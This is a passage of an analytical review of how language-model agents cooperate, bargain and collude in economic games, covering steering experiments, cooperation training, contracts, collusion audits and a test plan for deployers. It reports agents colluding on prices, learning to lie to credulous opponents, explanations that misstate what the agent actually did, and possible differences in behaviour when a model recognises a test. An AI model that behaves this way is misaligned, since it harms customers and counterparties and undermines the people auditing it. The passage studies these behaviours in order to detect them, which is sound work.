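The third explanation is that matrix games measure only how a model treats one partner whose payoffs it can see, when nobody else is affected and lying is either impossible or irrelevant. We couldn't predict from a high score how the model would treat suppliers, customers and colleagues it mistakes for enemies. This explanation fits the widest range of results, including the cartels, which involve cooperating with the same kind of partner as in the games. It also fits Abels and colleagues' finding that preferences measured in simple choices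 did not consistently predict play even in slightly richer games. But it would fit almost any result, because it claims only that the games leave things out.

The explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one thing at a time while keeping the model the same:

| Change | If instructions override disposition | If models discount simulated people | If matrix games are too narrow |
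|---|---|---|---|
| Tell players in a matrix game that only their own points count | Cooperation collapses | Little change | Little change |
| Tell models in the Arena to run a decent business | Misconduct mostly stops | Little change | Little change |
| Run the same business with real customers and suppliers | Little change | Misconduct mostly stops | Little change |
| Add customers who pay for the players' cooperation to a matrix game | Little change | Little change | Play starts to predict conduct in the market |

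More than one explanation could be right, in which case several of the changes would have some effect. The last test needs many models, because it checks whether those that protect the customers in the small game also refuse cartels in the large one. Andon Labs lists 63 models on its solo leaderboard and Affonso tested 25, so much of the data may already exist. Someone would still have to read the vending transcripts and count the lies and agreements, since a model's bank balance doesn't show how it earned the money.

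Andon Labs has begun something close to the third test with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents think up businesses and compete to make the largest profit from real customers. The early ventures include Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503. The agents have had few customers so far, so there has been little opportunity to observe whether they would mistreat them.

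## What follows when one narrow disposition replaces a range of human ones?

Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike when they face the same situation, but people differ a good deal. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 studies that sorted players of public goods games into types, with more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, and free-riding was frequent. The review *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes an experiment in which 25% of players contributed most of their money regardless of what the others gave.

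Critics object that a single model can't represent such a mixture. Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, measured how large the mismatch can be. They used a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 200 times each what they would do, and compared the answers with those of 96 people from an earlier experiment:

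| As second player | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 9% | 35.5% | 64% |
| Copies the first player's move | 38% | 29.5% | 29% |
| Does the opposite of the first player | 6% | 34% | 4.5% |
| Always defects | 47% | 1% | 2.5% |

The commonest human type, the player who always defects, was almost absent from both models' answers.

### One model and many people

The table, however, compares two different kinds of variation. The human percentages show how 96 people differ from one another, while each model's percentages show how much one model varies when asked the same question repeatedly. Mei and colleagues note the same problem in their own data, because their human players mostly made each choice once. They conclude that a difference between the human and chatbot distributions is uninformative in itself. A person who played the dictator game 30 times might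 also give $50 every time, and that consistency wouldn't make them unrepresentative.

A model can pass for human in each choice it makes even if many copies of it would behave very differently from a group of people. In Mei and colleagues' version of the Turing test, a judge sees one choice by a chatbot and one by a random person, and picks whichever is more common among people. A chatbot that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time. In the opening round of the prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to defect. A thousand copies of such a chatbot would therefore all defect, even though about 45% of the students cooperated.

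Narrowness starts to matter when one model fills many posts. If a thousand landlords each hire a letting agent, their tenants will meet some lenient agents and some strict ones. If all thousand use the same model with similar instructions, their tenants will meet only the range of behaviour that model shows. Mei and colleagues see advantages in consistency, since it makes an agent easier to predict, but they also worry about losing the variety of personalities and strategies found among people.

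### Misjudging other people

An adviser with an unusual disposition may wrongly assume that other people share it. In a hypothetical example, two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. The stag brings each hunter 4 points if both hunt it, and nothing to a hunter who goes alone. A hare always brings 3. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability p expects 4p points from it, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above 75%.

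Suppose an AI adviser assumes that people cooperate as readily as ChatGPT-4 did on its first move, about 92% of the time. It calculates that joining the stag hunt will earn 3.7 points on average, so it tells its client to join. If people join only 45% of the time, the rate at which the students cooperated, the client earns 1.8 points on average instead of the 3 it could have had for certain. Both rates come from the prisoner's dilemma, and people would probably join a stag hunt more than 45% of the time, because joining is the best response to a partner who joins. But the example shows how an adviser can harm its client by overestimating how often others cooperate, even if the adviser isn't generous to anyone itself.

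The example also assumes that the adviser expects others to behave as it would, which may not be the case. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2023) tested GPT-4's forecasts of how much people give away. The researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions from dictator game experiments in 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people would choose. In 94 standard experiments, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 42.4% of the money on average, but they gave 30.6%. The forecast was too high in 74 of the 94.

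For 41 of those experiments, the researchers could compare the full range of choices:

| Amount given | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 identified the three most popular choices but greatly overestimated how many people would be extremely generous. In eight further experiments, dictators could also take money from the other player. GPT-4 predicted that they would give money on average, but on average they took it.

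These errors don't look like simple projection, because ChatGPT-4 split the money equally every time it played the dictator in Mei and colleagues' study, yet GPT-4 predicted fewer equal splits than people make. Its predictions evidently reflected a varied population, but in the wrong proportions. Capraro and colleagues suggest that its training data may portray people too favourably, or that training on human feedback may have made its answers more optimistic, but they couldn't establish the cause.

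Bauer and colleagues found a larger error in their two-step prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 estimated a 65.3% chance that a person would return cooperation and a 58.8% chance that a person would cooperate after a defection. The true rates were 47% and 16%. The human participants guessed much more accurately, averaging 48.6% and 19.6%.

Overestimating people's kindness does not always lead to kind advice. In this game, a first player who cooperates gets 30 points if the second player cooperates and 5 otherwise. A first player who defects gets 50 if the second player cooperates anyway and 10 otherwise. The average earnings are then:

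| | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| If people respond as GPT-4 forecast | 21.3 | 33.5 |
| As people actually respond | 16.8 | 16.4 |

A client who believed GPT-4's forecast and wanted the most points would defect, expecting most people to forgive the defection. Defecting actually earned no more than cooperating and left the other player much worse off. GPT-4 cooperated as first player in 88% of its answers, so its own play was considerably more cooperative than the advice its forecasts would support.

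Later versions of GPT-4 were also too optimistic. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) found that GPT-4o overestimated altruism in dictator games, and *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo overestimated cooperation in the two-step game. But all of these models come from one developer and are at least two years old, and how much the models themselves cooperate has changed considerably between versions, so these results are a poor basis for judging the models of late 2026.

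Models can also underestimate how much others will cooperate. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), AI agents played a public goods game in groups where 20% of the members were "anchoring" agents, meant to set a cooperative example. The other agents underestimated how much their group would contribute. They were forecasting other AI agents, though, and a model might underestimate those and still overestimate how much people will cooperate.

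A bad forecast does the most damage when someone acts on it, and *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* cites evidence that people often follow AI advice, even when it encourages them to break ethical rules. It found that GPT-3.5's advice about giving accounted for reciprocity but not for strategic risk, the danger the stag hunter faces from not knowing what the other side will do.

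Better data can improve a model's forecasts without making it less cooperative. Teo's review of fifteen studies cites work by Kolluri and colleagues, who trained a model on people's responses in past social science experiments. The trained model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distributions of answers than the original model's. Before recommending anything, an adviser could also look up how often people have cooperated in similar situations.

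### Losing useful variety

Selfish and suspicious people can be useful. Someone who always looks for a way to cheat will notice when a proposed scheme is easy to cheat. If a council tested a voluntary recycling charge on simulated residents that all ran on GPT-4, almost none of them would plan to avoid paying it.

People who punish defection also discourage it, which protects others, including unconditional cooperators. That protection disappears if forgiving agents replace them. In Bauer and colleagues' game, a first player who defects against a person earns 16.4 points on average, slightly less than one who cooperates. GPT-4 returned cooperation in 93% of its answers and forgave defection in 68.5%, so if it replaced the human second players, cooperating would earn 28.3 points and defecting 37.4. The most cooperative recent models retaliate more, so replacing people with them would weaken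 that protection less.

Adding cooperative agents to a group may work better than replacing its members with them. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that players who contribute consistently can lead others to contribute larger amounts, and to do so more often. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, the anchoring agents also raised cooperation, but mainly by improving the conditions that the other agents responded to. The other agents became less willing to contribute relative to what they expected from their group. A few unconditional givers can therefore raise total contributions while making free-riding more attractive.

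Variety matters for ideas too. Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler, which translates programs into a form that computers can run. The agents could talk to one another but still duplicated projects and ran into similar problems. In a separate writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A company that asks 30 copies of a model for one product idea each may get many fewer than 30 different ideas.

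Groups of AI agents can also fail to use the different information their members hold. In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four copies of a model, which discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups of every model except Mythos 5 chose the better option less than half the time. They went wrong because members didn't treat their private facts as important, or because the others favored the apparent consensus over a lone dissenter.

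The experiment shows that giving copies of a model different information doesn't guarantee a useful second opinion, at least for most of the models tested. An agent may drop an objection because it wants to get along or because it doesn't see that its private fact matters, and we can't tell which from the votes. The experiment also doesn't show that the groups failed because their members were copies of the same model. Human groups make the same mistake, as Anthropic notes, and the results don't include mixed groups running several models.

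### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose one model fills a thousand posts and has a 5% chance of mishandling a certain kind of case. On an average day when every post meets such a case, 50 of them get it wrong, however similar the posts are. Similarity changes how far the number can stray from 50. If ρ is the correlation between any two posts' errors, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is

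√[1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 999ρ)].

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the typical distance is about 7, so almost every day brings between 30 and 70 mistakes. A ρ of only 0.1 raises the typical distance to about 69. With a ρ of 1, all thousand posts are right on 19 days out of 20 and all are wrong on the remaining day. If the posts are freight brokers, a day with 50 bad contracts is an ordinary cost of business, but a day with 1,000 might bankrupt the firm.

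Correlation also makes second opinions less useful. If three independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. With three copies of one adviser, which all make the same mistakes, it will still be right only 80% of the time.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, each set up a program that requested service about 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have done little harm, but together they made 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117.

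#### Models that reason to a fixed depth

Adding randomness does not turn copies of a model into a varied population, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, under 360 combinations of settings, including how randomly the model picked its words.

In one of the games, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero. Game theorists call the number of these steps a player takes the player's level. People stop at different levels, and their guesses average about 37. Each Qwen model tended to settle on one or two numbers, and the largest model chose 44.44 practically every time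 at every randomness setting.

More capable models can share a different mistake. In an earlier experiment that Teo describes, frontier models guessed about 18. Two-thirds of the human average is about 25, so 18 would be too low against people, and all the copies would err in the same direction.

The other game was a public goods game in which groups of four played ten rounds, with 20 tokens per player in each round. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 tokens over the game. Contributions rose slightly on average for models of every size. Even when a prompt identified the final round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

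Teo concludes that the models recall a contribution level that suits the type of game and keep to it, without updating their beliefs as play goes on. But the contributions may stay steady for a simpler reason. When asked how much it would give for various contributions by others, the largest model matched them about as closely as human conditional cooperators do. Among people, free-riders give such players a reason to cut back. A group of four similar models may contain no free-rider, in which case uniformity helped the group because no member had a reason to start cutting back.

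Teo compared the spread of choices using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average distance between models and people was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every size. A distance of 0.40 means that, for some amount, the share of players who gave that much or less differed by 40 percentage points between the two groups. Higher randomness widened the cluster of models' choices without creating the separate types found among people. Pooling differently configured models did more, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200.

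This suggests using several different models, rather than one model with more randomness, to reduce correlated error. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that models have become more alike in competitive play, so mixing models from different developers should add more variety in cooperation than in competition. But even a mixture as varied as people might not contain the same types in the same proportions.

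#### Models told to imitate people

Asking a model to act like a person doesn't reliably work either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* describes 100-round games in which the prompt told each of five small open models that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. The prompt called the two moves "blue" and "yellow" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

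People in an earlier experiment cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed, since a stranger has less chance to repay a favour. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones. Phi and Llama, unlike people, cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%.

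Each model played each version only once, so Phi's figures in particular could be due to chance. These models and Teo's are also far weaker than the best current ones, which do respond to a final round. Still, a researcher who used Qwen to find out whether customers behave worse with strangers would have concluded that they don't.

### Is the median the right standard?

Some roles call for someone better than the median human. Parties in a dispute look for a mediator who is more patient and even-handed than most, families want a carer who is kinder than most, and a judge who was only as resistant to bribes as the average person would be unfit for the bench. If an AI system behaves better than the median human in the ways a role requires, that difference is a reason to appoint it.

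Consistency can also be a merit. Two tenants with the same complaint should get the same answer, and uniform treatment means the answer doesn't depend on which of them happens to get a harsh official.

But a standard for one post may not suit a whole profession. Parties who dislike one mediator can choose another, and someone who loses in court can often appeal to different judges. If every judge were a copy of one model, an appeal would go to a judge with the same blind spots as the first, and no dissenting opinion would show that something was wrong. A profession can hold all its members to a high standard of honesty and still benefit from their disagreements about hard cases.

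How human-like an AI system needs to be also depends on whether its task is to represent people, predict them or serve them. Courts pick jurors from the general public because a jury is supposed to represent it. An AI system that stood in for a jury, a citizens' panel or a sample of survey respondents would need to reproduce the human distribution, including its selfish and suspicious members. A single model set to the human median would fail at this, as would a generous one, because neither would reproduce the variation among people. An agent representing a single client would instead need to reflect that client's wishes, however unusual.

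Predicting what people will do requires accurate beliefs about them, but the forecaster's own conduct is irrelevant. A model that would never keep all the money in a dictator game can still correctly predict that about a third of people do.

AI systems can serve people well without behaving like them or varying as they do. Qwen imitated people very poorly in the 100-round games with fixed partners, but it and its partner each earned 300 points, while people averaged 212. It would have earned nothing against someone who always defected, so even an agent that only has to serve its client needs to predict how the people it meets will behave. A mediator that never bluffs still has to expect bluffing from the parties, and GPT-4's forecasts suggest that a cooperative model may expect too little bluffing.

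## Can the disposition be tested and adjusted to fit a role?

A mediator, a buyer's agent and a pricing manager need different dispositions, but a business may want to use the same general-purpose model for all three roles. Researchers can make some models more or less generous by altering their internal activity, and one training method produces agents that mostly cooperate with cooperators and resist exploitation. Nearly all of this work used small open models, so a business that rents a frontier model will have to rely more on testing.

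### Where the disposition comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, its developer trains it on examples of good answers and rewards it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. One explanation for cooperative chatbots is that post-training makes them nicer.

Evidence from small models suggests the opposite. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models before and after post-training, with copies of each model playing one another for 200 rounds. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, models without post-training cooperated 53% to 54% of the time, and fully trained ones 9% to 12%. The higher rate is close to the 50% expected from random choice, and it hardly changed with the payoffs. Post-training may therefore have replaced near-random choice, rather than a cooperative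 disposition, with self-interest.

Showing the fully trained models 40 earlier rounds instead of 2 also lowered their cooperation by about 11 percentage points on average across six games, compared with about 1 point for models without post-training. A short test could therefore overstate how well cooperation will last in a long business relationship.

A model's cooperation can depend on how the moves are labeled. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in every round when they had to answer with only the name of a move. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, but remained when they removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs. A purchasing agent doesn't choose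 between options labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", so its play in the standard game may reveal little about how it will buy.

### Changing a model from the inside

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the activations that affect giving in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers.

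The experiment began with two dictator game prompts that differed by one word. The model gave away 49.1% of the money on average when the prompt described it as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the word was "selfish". With neither word, it gave 46.4%.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They measured how much each feature's activation differed between the generous and selfish prompts, and repeated this with eight reworded pairs. Of the features that differed in the same direction every time, they kept the 2,048 with the largest differences, about 0.024% of all features. These were concentrated in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20. Some made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, while others did the same for "split" and "equal".

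To check that the features affected giving, the researchers ran the selfish prompt with the features set to their values under the generous one, and vice versa. The model's giving moved strongly towards its level under the other prompt. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were more active in multi-step reasoning than in tasks about sentiment or stereotypes. Changing those features cut giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 328 unclassified features picked at random.

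Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add to the model's activations under a neutral prompt. Adding it moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing. It also worked in other games. As the investor in a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without the adjustment, 43.2% when it was added and 2.8% when it was subtracted. The adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it was not just raising or lowering every number.

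In the ultimatum game, the generous setting raised both the offers the model made and the smallest offer it would accept. The setting therefore seems to strengthen the model's preference for equal shares as well as its willingness to give. A buyer's agent with this setting might concede more when it is ahead but also refuse more deals when it is behind.

#### When words and choices diverge

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a simpler method on another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They had it answer 50 moral dilemmas, with some prompts encouraging altruism and others self-interest. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt gave them a "persona vector", which they could add at layer 20 at any strength. In the dictator game, the model gave away $15 of its $100 without the vector and $55 with it added at a strength of 3.

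Steering the model towards selfishness worked poorly. Weak negative settings reduced giving slightly, but stronger ones increased it in both the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale. The model also already gave so little that it had less room than Llama to become more selfish. At extreme settings, it sometimes switched between English and Chinese or gave reasons that didn't match its choice.

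The model's words and choices diverged most clearly when the researchers steered it towards forgiveness. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it before, stronger steering led another AI model to rate its responses as more forgiving, even though its choices became less forgiving. The steered model's responses mentioned "rebuilding confidence", and it sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, its responses more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties and discussed what it might gain by investing. In a game about making amends for a loss, strong altruism steering tripled the ratings but raised the payment by only half. A deployer who judged these agents by their explanations would have overestimated how much steering changed their behaviour.

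Sun and Zhang also built a separate vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be. It changed the model's forecasts more than the original altruism vector did, so a developer might be able to keep a mediator generous while teaching it to expect less generosity from the parties.

#### Prompts and further training

Both methods require access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models usually don't have. These customers can change the prompt, but this is unreliable. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), even recent models instructed to be selfless did not consistently give away most of the money as proposers in ultimatum games. Requests to bargain hard also had little effect in Anthropic's office market.

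Further training can have a more lasting effect. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and Chen (2025) used a small set of artificial examples to train some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The two groups then behaved differently in moral dilemmas and when setting prices against a rival.

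### Training agents to cooperate and retaliate

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that this training removes cooperation when each agent is rewarded only for its own points. Models from several families became greedy in all three games tested.

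In one game, Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, both agents get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages, then claim coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each and average 5 × (10 + 1)/2 = 27.5 points a round. If they are honest about their hands and let the winner take everything, each gets 100 points half the time, or 50 on average.

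Piche and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the two players' total points, which is the same as giving them a payoff weight (b) of 0.5. These agents did almost perfectly together, but lost badly to greedy ones:

| Agent | Partner | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Maximises the total | Maximises the total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Maximises the total | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
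| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Maximises the total | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The last three rows show agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move according to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did after it than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment, in simplified form, uses

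own advantage + k × partner's advantage × own recent advantages,

where k sets how much the partner's result matters. Suppose k is 1 and a concession costs the agent 1 point and gives its partner 2. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 1, the formula gives −1 + 2 = 1, so training makes the concession more likely. If they add up to −1, it gives −1 − 2 = −3, so training makes the concession less likely. The agent learns to help its partner when things have been going well and to stop when they haven't. It needs to know its partner's advantage only during training.

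An Advantage Alignment agent earned nearly as much against a greedy partner as another greedy agent would have. The greedy partner earned 30.0 points, when it could have earned 41.6 by playing the same way as the agent. But Advantage Alignment agents also took somewhat more than their share from partners that cooperated unconditionally.

The researchers also tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a fixed one. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with reasoning set to low, the learner pulled ahead after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes said falsely that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed fewer coins. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner failed to pull ahead and ended up cooperating.

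The training was not always stable. Two of eight runs with Qwen models ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, another small model, ended in garbled output. Prompting the original Qwen model to play something like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the two games about dividing goods.

### Does training for toughness bring back deception?

An agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to be honest when lying would increase its profit. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling experiment, nothing in the training rewarded deception, but the trained agents' honesty scores still fell, by 0.35 for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers on a scale from 0 to 4. Honesty also fell when the researchers tested the agents on more expensive goods.

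The trained agents relied heavily on messages. In one comparison, removing the messages cut the trained buyer's price advantage from about 22% of the surplus to 1%. The trained seller still got high prices, but it closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. When both sides were trained together, they made fewer deals and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus, so joint training did not produce a fair compromise.

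However, greedy agents do not always lie. When Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents against copies of themselves, the agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. The false claims appeared when a learner faced GPT-OSS-120B, which believed them. This suggests that agents learn to lie when lying works, so those that stay honest against sceptical opponents may learn to lie to credulous ones.

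Effective bargaining does not require frequent lying. *PieArena* reports that Grok 4 got competitive results with a lie rate of about 11%, while Gemini 3 Pro, another strong negotiator, had a rate of about 40%. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), GPT-5's bids became more deceptive when it was explicitly permitted to deceive, but its win rate did not improve.

A developer can train a model to be both tough and honest, but has to reward both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite earlier work by Liao and colleagues, who suppressed lying in a small bargaining model by using a falsehood detector and changing the rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained an AI buyer that learned to keep more than twice as much of the surplus as much larger models did. It also developed what they call sophisticated linguistic persuasion, so anyone deploying such a buyer should check whether its claims are true.

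### Contracts that agents write themselves

Enforceable contracts let even selfish agents rely on each other's promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested such contracts with two agents crossing a board of red and blue squares. Each step used up a chip of the square's colour, and one agent had only red chips for these squares while the other had only blue. Reaching the goal earned an agent 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it had left.

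The agents could promise to pay for each other's steps but could later refuse. On average, models failed to honour 32% of these promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have occurred because the agents ran out of chips.

In other games, the agents first negotiated a contract about who would pay for which squares, and software then enforced it. The share of games in which both agents reached the goal rose from 60% to 79%. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another AI model interpreted it, the share was 57%. Agents with these contracts often treated them as sufficient and declined further trades they needed.

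On some boards, one agent could reach the goal alone while the other needed help. The enforced contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger agent's. In about half of these contracts, each agent paid for the same number of squares, although only one needed help. Similarly, a buyer that could easily switch suppliers might gain little if its agent agreed to an even exchange with a supplier that had no other customers.

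The terms were less even when the contracts transferred points instead, and agents on unequal boards often agreed that only one side would receive any. GPT-4.1, playing the stronger side, also negotiated a larger net gain when the agents could see each other's position (12.9 points) than when they couldn't (5.1). A principal with a strong alternative to a deal may therefore want its agent to reveal it, while one with a weak alternative has reason to keep it private.

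The experiment paired each of six models with a copy of itself, and the pairs had no dealings beyond a single game. Enforceable contracts are also dangerous because they could sustain a cartel as effectively as a useful exchange.

### Auditing for collusion

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect collusion within teams of agents that are supposed to work towards a common goal, such as allocating software tasks or moving supplies between hospitals. The researchers give two agents in a team a private channel and examine both what the pair say and what they do.

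To measure actions, the researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is how many points it fell short of the best it could have done given everyone else's choices. They subtract the pair's average regret from the other agents' average. If the others fell 6 points short on average and the pair fell 2 short, the pair had an advantage of 4. Another AI model scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

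Nobody told the agents to collude. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the message score by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but mostly don't act on the plan. A larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini found a gain from the model's actions, but the researchers had chosen that model because it looked suspicious in the first test.

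An auditor who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm here, but would have missed the harm in Anthropic's pricing experiment, where agents fixed prices by copying a public listings board. An audit of a pricing agent therefore needs to compare its prices with those that independent competitors would charge.

Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records significantly reduced collusion in Colosseum. Coalitions in the hospital task were more effective when they included the agent that distributed supplies, so an agent with that much control needs closer supervision. A practical limitation of the method is that the auditor has to know which agents might be working together.

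### A test plan for deployers

A deployer can first have the agent play a long series of games or negotiations against scripted counterparties. One should always defect, one should lie about its costs, and one should behave well until the final round. Another should cooperate throughout, because an agent that refused to deal with anyone would pass the other three tests. The deployer can then work out how exploitable the agent is from what each counterparty earned. GPT-OSS-120B's losses came from an opponent that learned through practice, so for high-stakes roles the deployer should also test the agent against an opponent trained to exploit it.

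The next test measures how much the agent concedes when the tester knows both sides' limits. If a buyer would pay up to $80 and the seller would accept $40, an average price of $66 gives the buyer $14 of the $40 surplus, or 35%. The tester should also vary what the agent knows. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 56% of the surplus as a buyer when both sides knew each other's limits, but only 35% when it alone knew them. The tester should then repeat the offers with a seller who pleads hardship.

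A test for harm to others needs a third party whose losses the tester can measure, such as customers who pay more when two sellers stop competing. The tester should record what the agent does as well as what it says, because its words and actions didn't match in the steering experiments and the collusion audits.

The deployer needs to repeat all of these tests with the agent's real instructions, tools and spending limits, and again after every model update, because cooperation can change sharply between versions. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so the deployer should check a sample of real deals too.

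Detecting rare failures takes many trials. An agent that lies in 1% of deals has about a 37% chance of telling no lies in 100 test deals and a 5% chance of telling none in 300. If it handled 100,000 deals a year, it would lie in about 1,000 of them.

The table applies the tests to five roles. The author inferred the ratings from the studies, and no single study reports them.

| Role | Defectors and liars | Concessions | Harm to third parties | Reason not to deploy |
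|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | Medium: someone may lie to obtain money or medicine | Low: generosity with time is part of the job | Medium: other patients may need the same help | Grants harmful requests when someone pleads |
| Mediator | High: both sides may exaggerate | Medium: terms may drift towards the pushier side | Medium: a settlement may affect children or creditors | Gives better terms to the side that lies more |
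| Purchasing negotiator | High: suppliers may invent costs | High: the principal pays for every concession | Medium: a deal may harm workers or residents | Overpays, or lies to get a lower price |
| Pricing manager | Low: a rival that undercuts helps customers | Low: it sets prices without bargaining | High: customers pay for collusion | Keeps prices high because its rivals do |
| Crisis adviser | High: an adversary may bluff | High: yielding and refusing to yield can both be disastrous | High: many lives are at risk | Recommends escalation under time pressure |

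The same behaviour can be a strength in one role and a fault in another. Retaliation, for example, protects a purchasing negotiator but can help a pricing manager enforce a cartel. The deployer should therefore set a separate pass mark for each role instead of combining the results into one cooperation score.

For a mediator, the most useful test is to run the same dispute twice. In the first run, both parties state honestly what they would accept. In the second, one party exaggerates its losses and everything else stays the same. If the exaggeration brings that party a better settlement, the mediator is rewarding dishonesty, even if each settlement looks fair on its own.

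Escalation in a simulation is a good reason to reject a model as a crisis adviser, but restraint is only weak evidence that the model would give sound advice in a real crisis.
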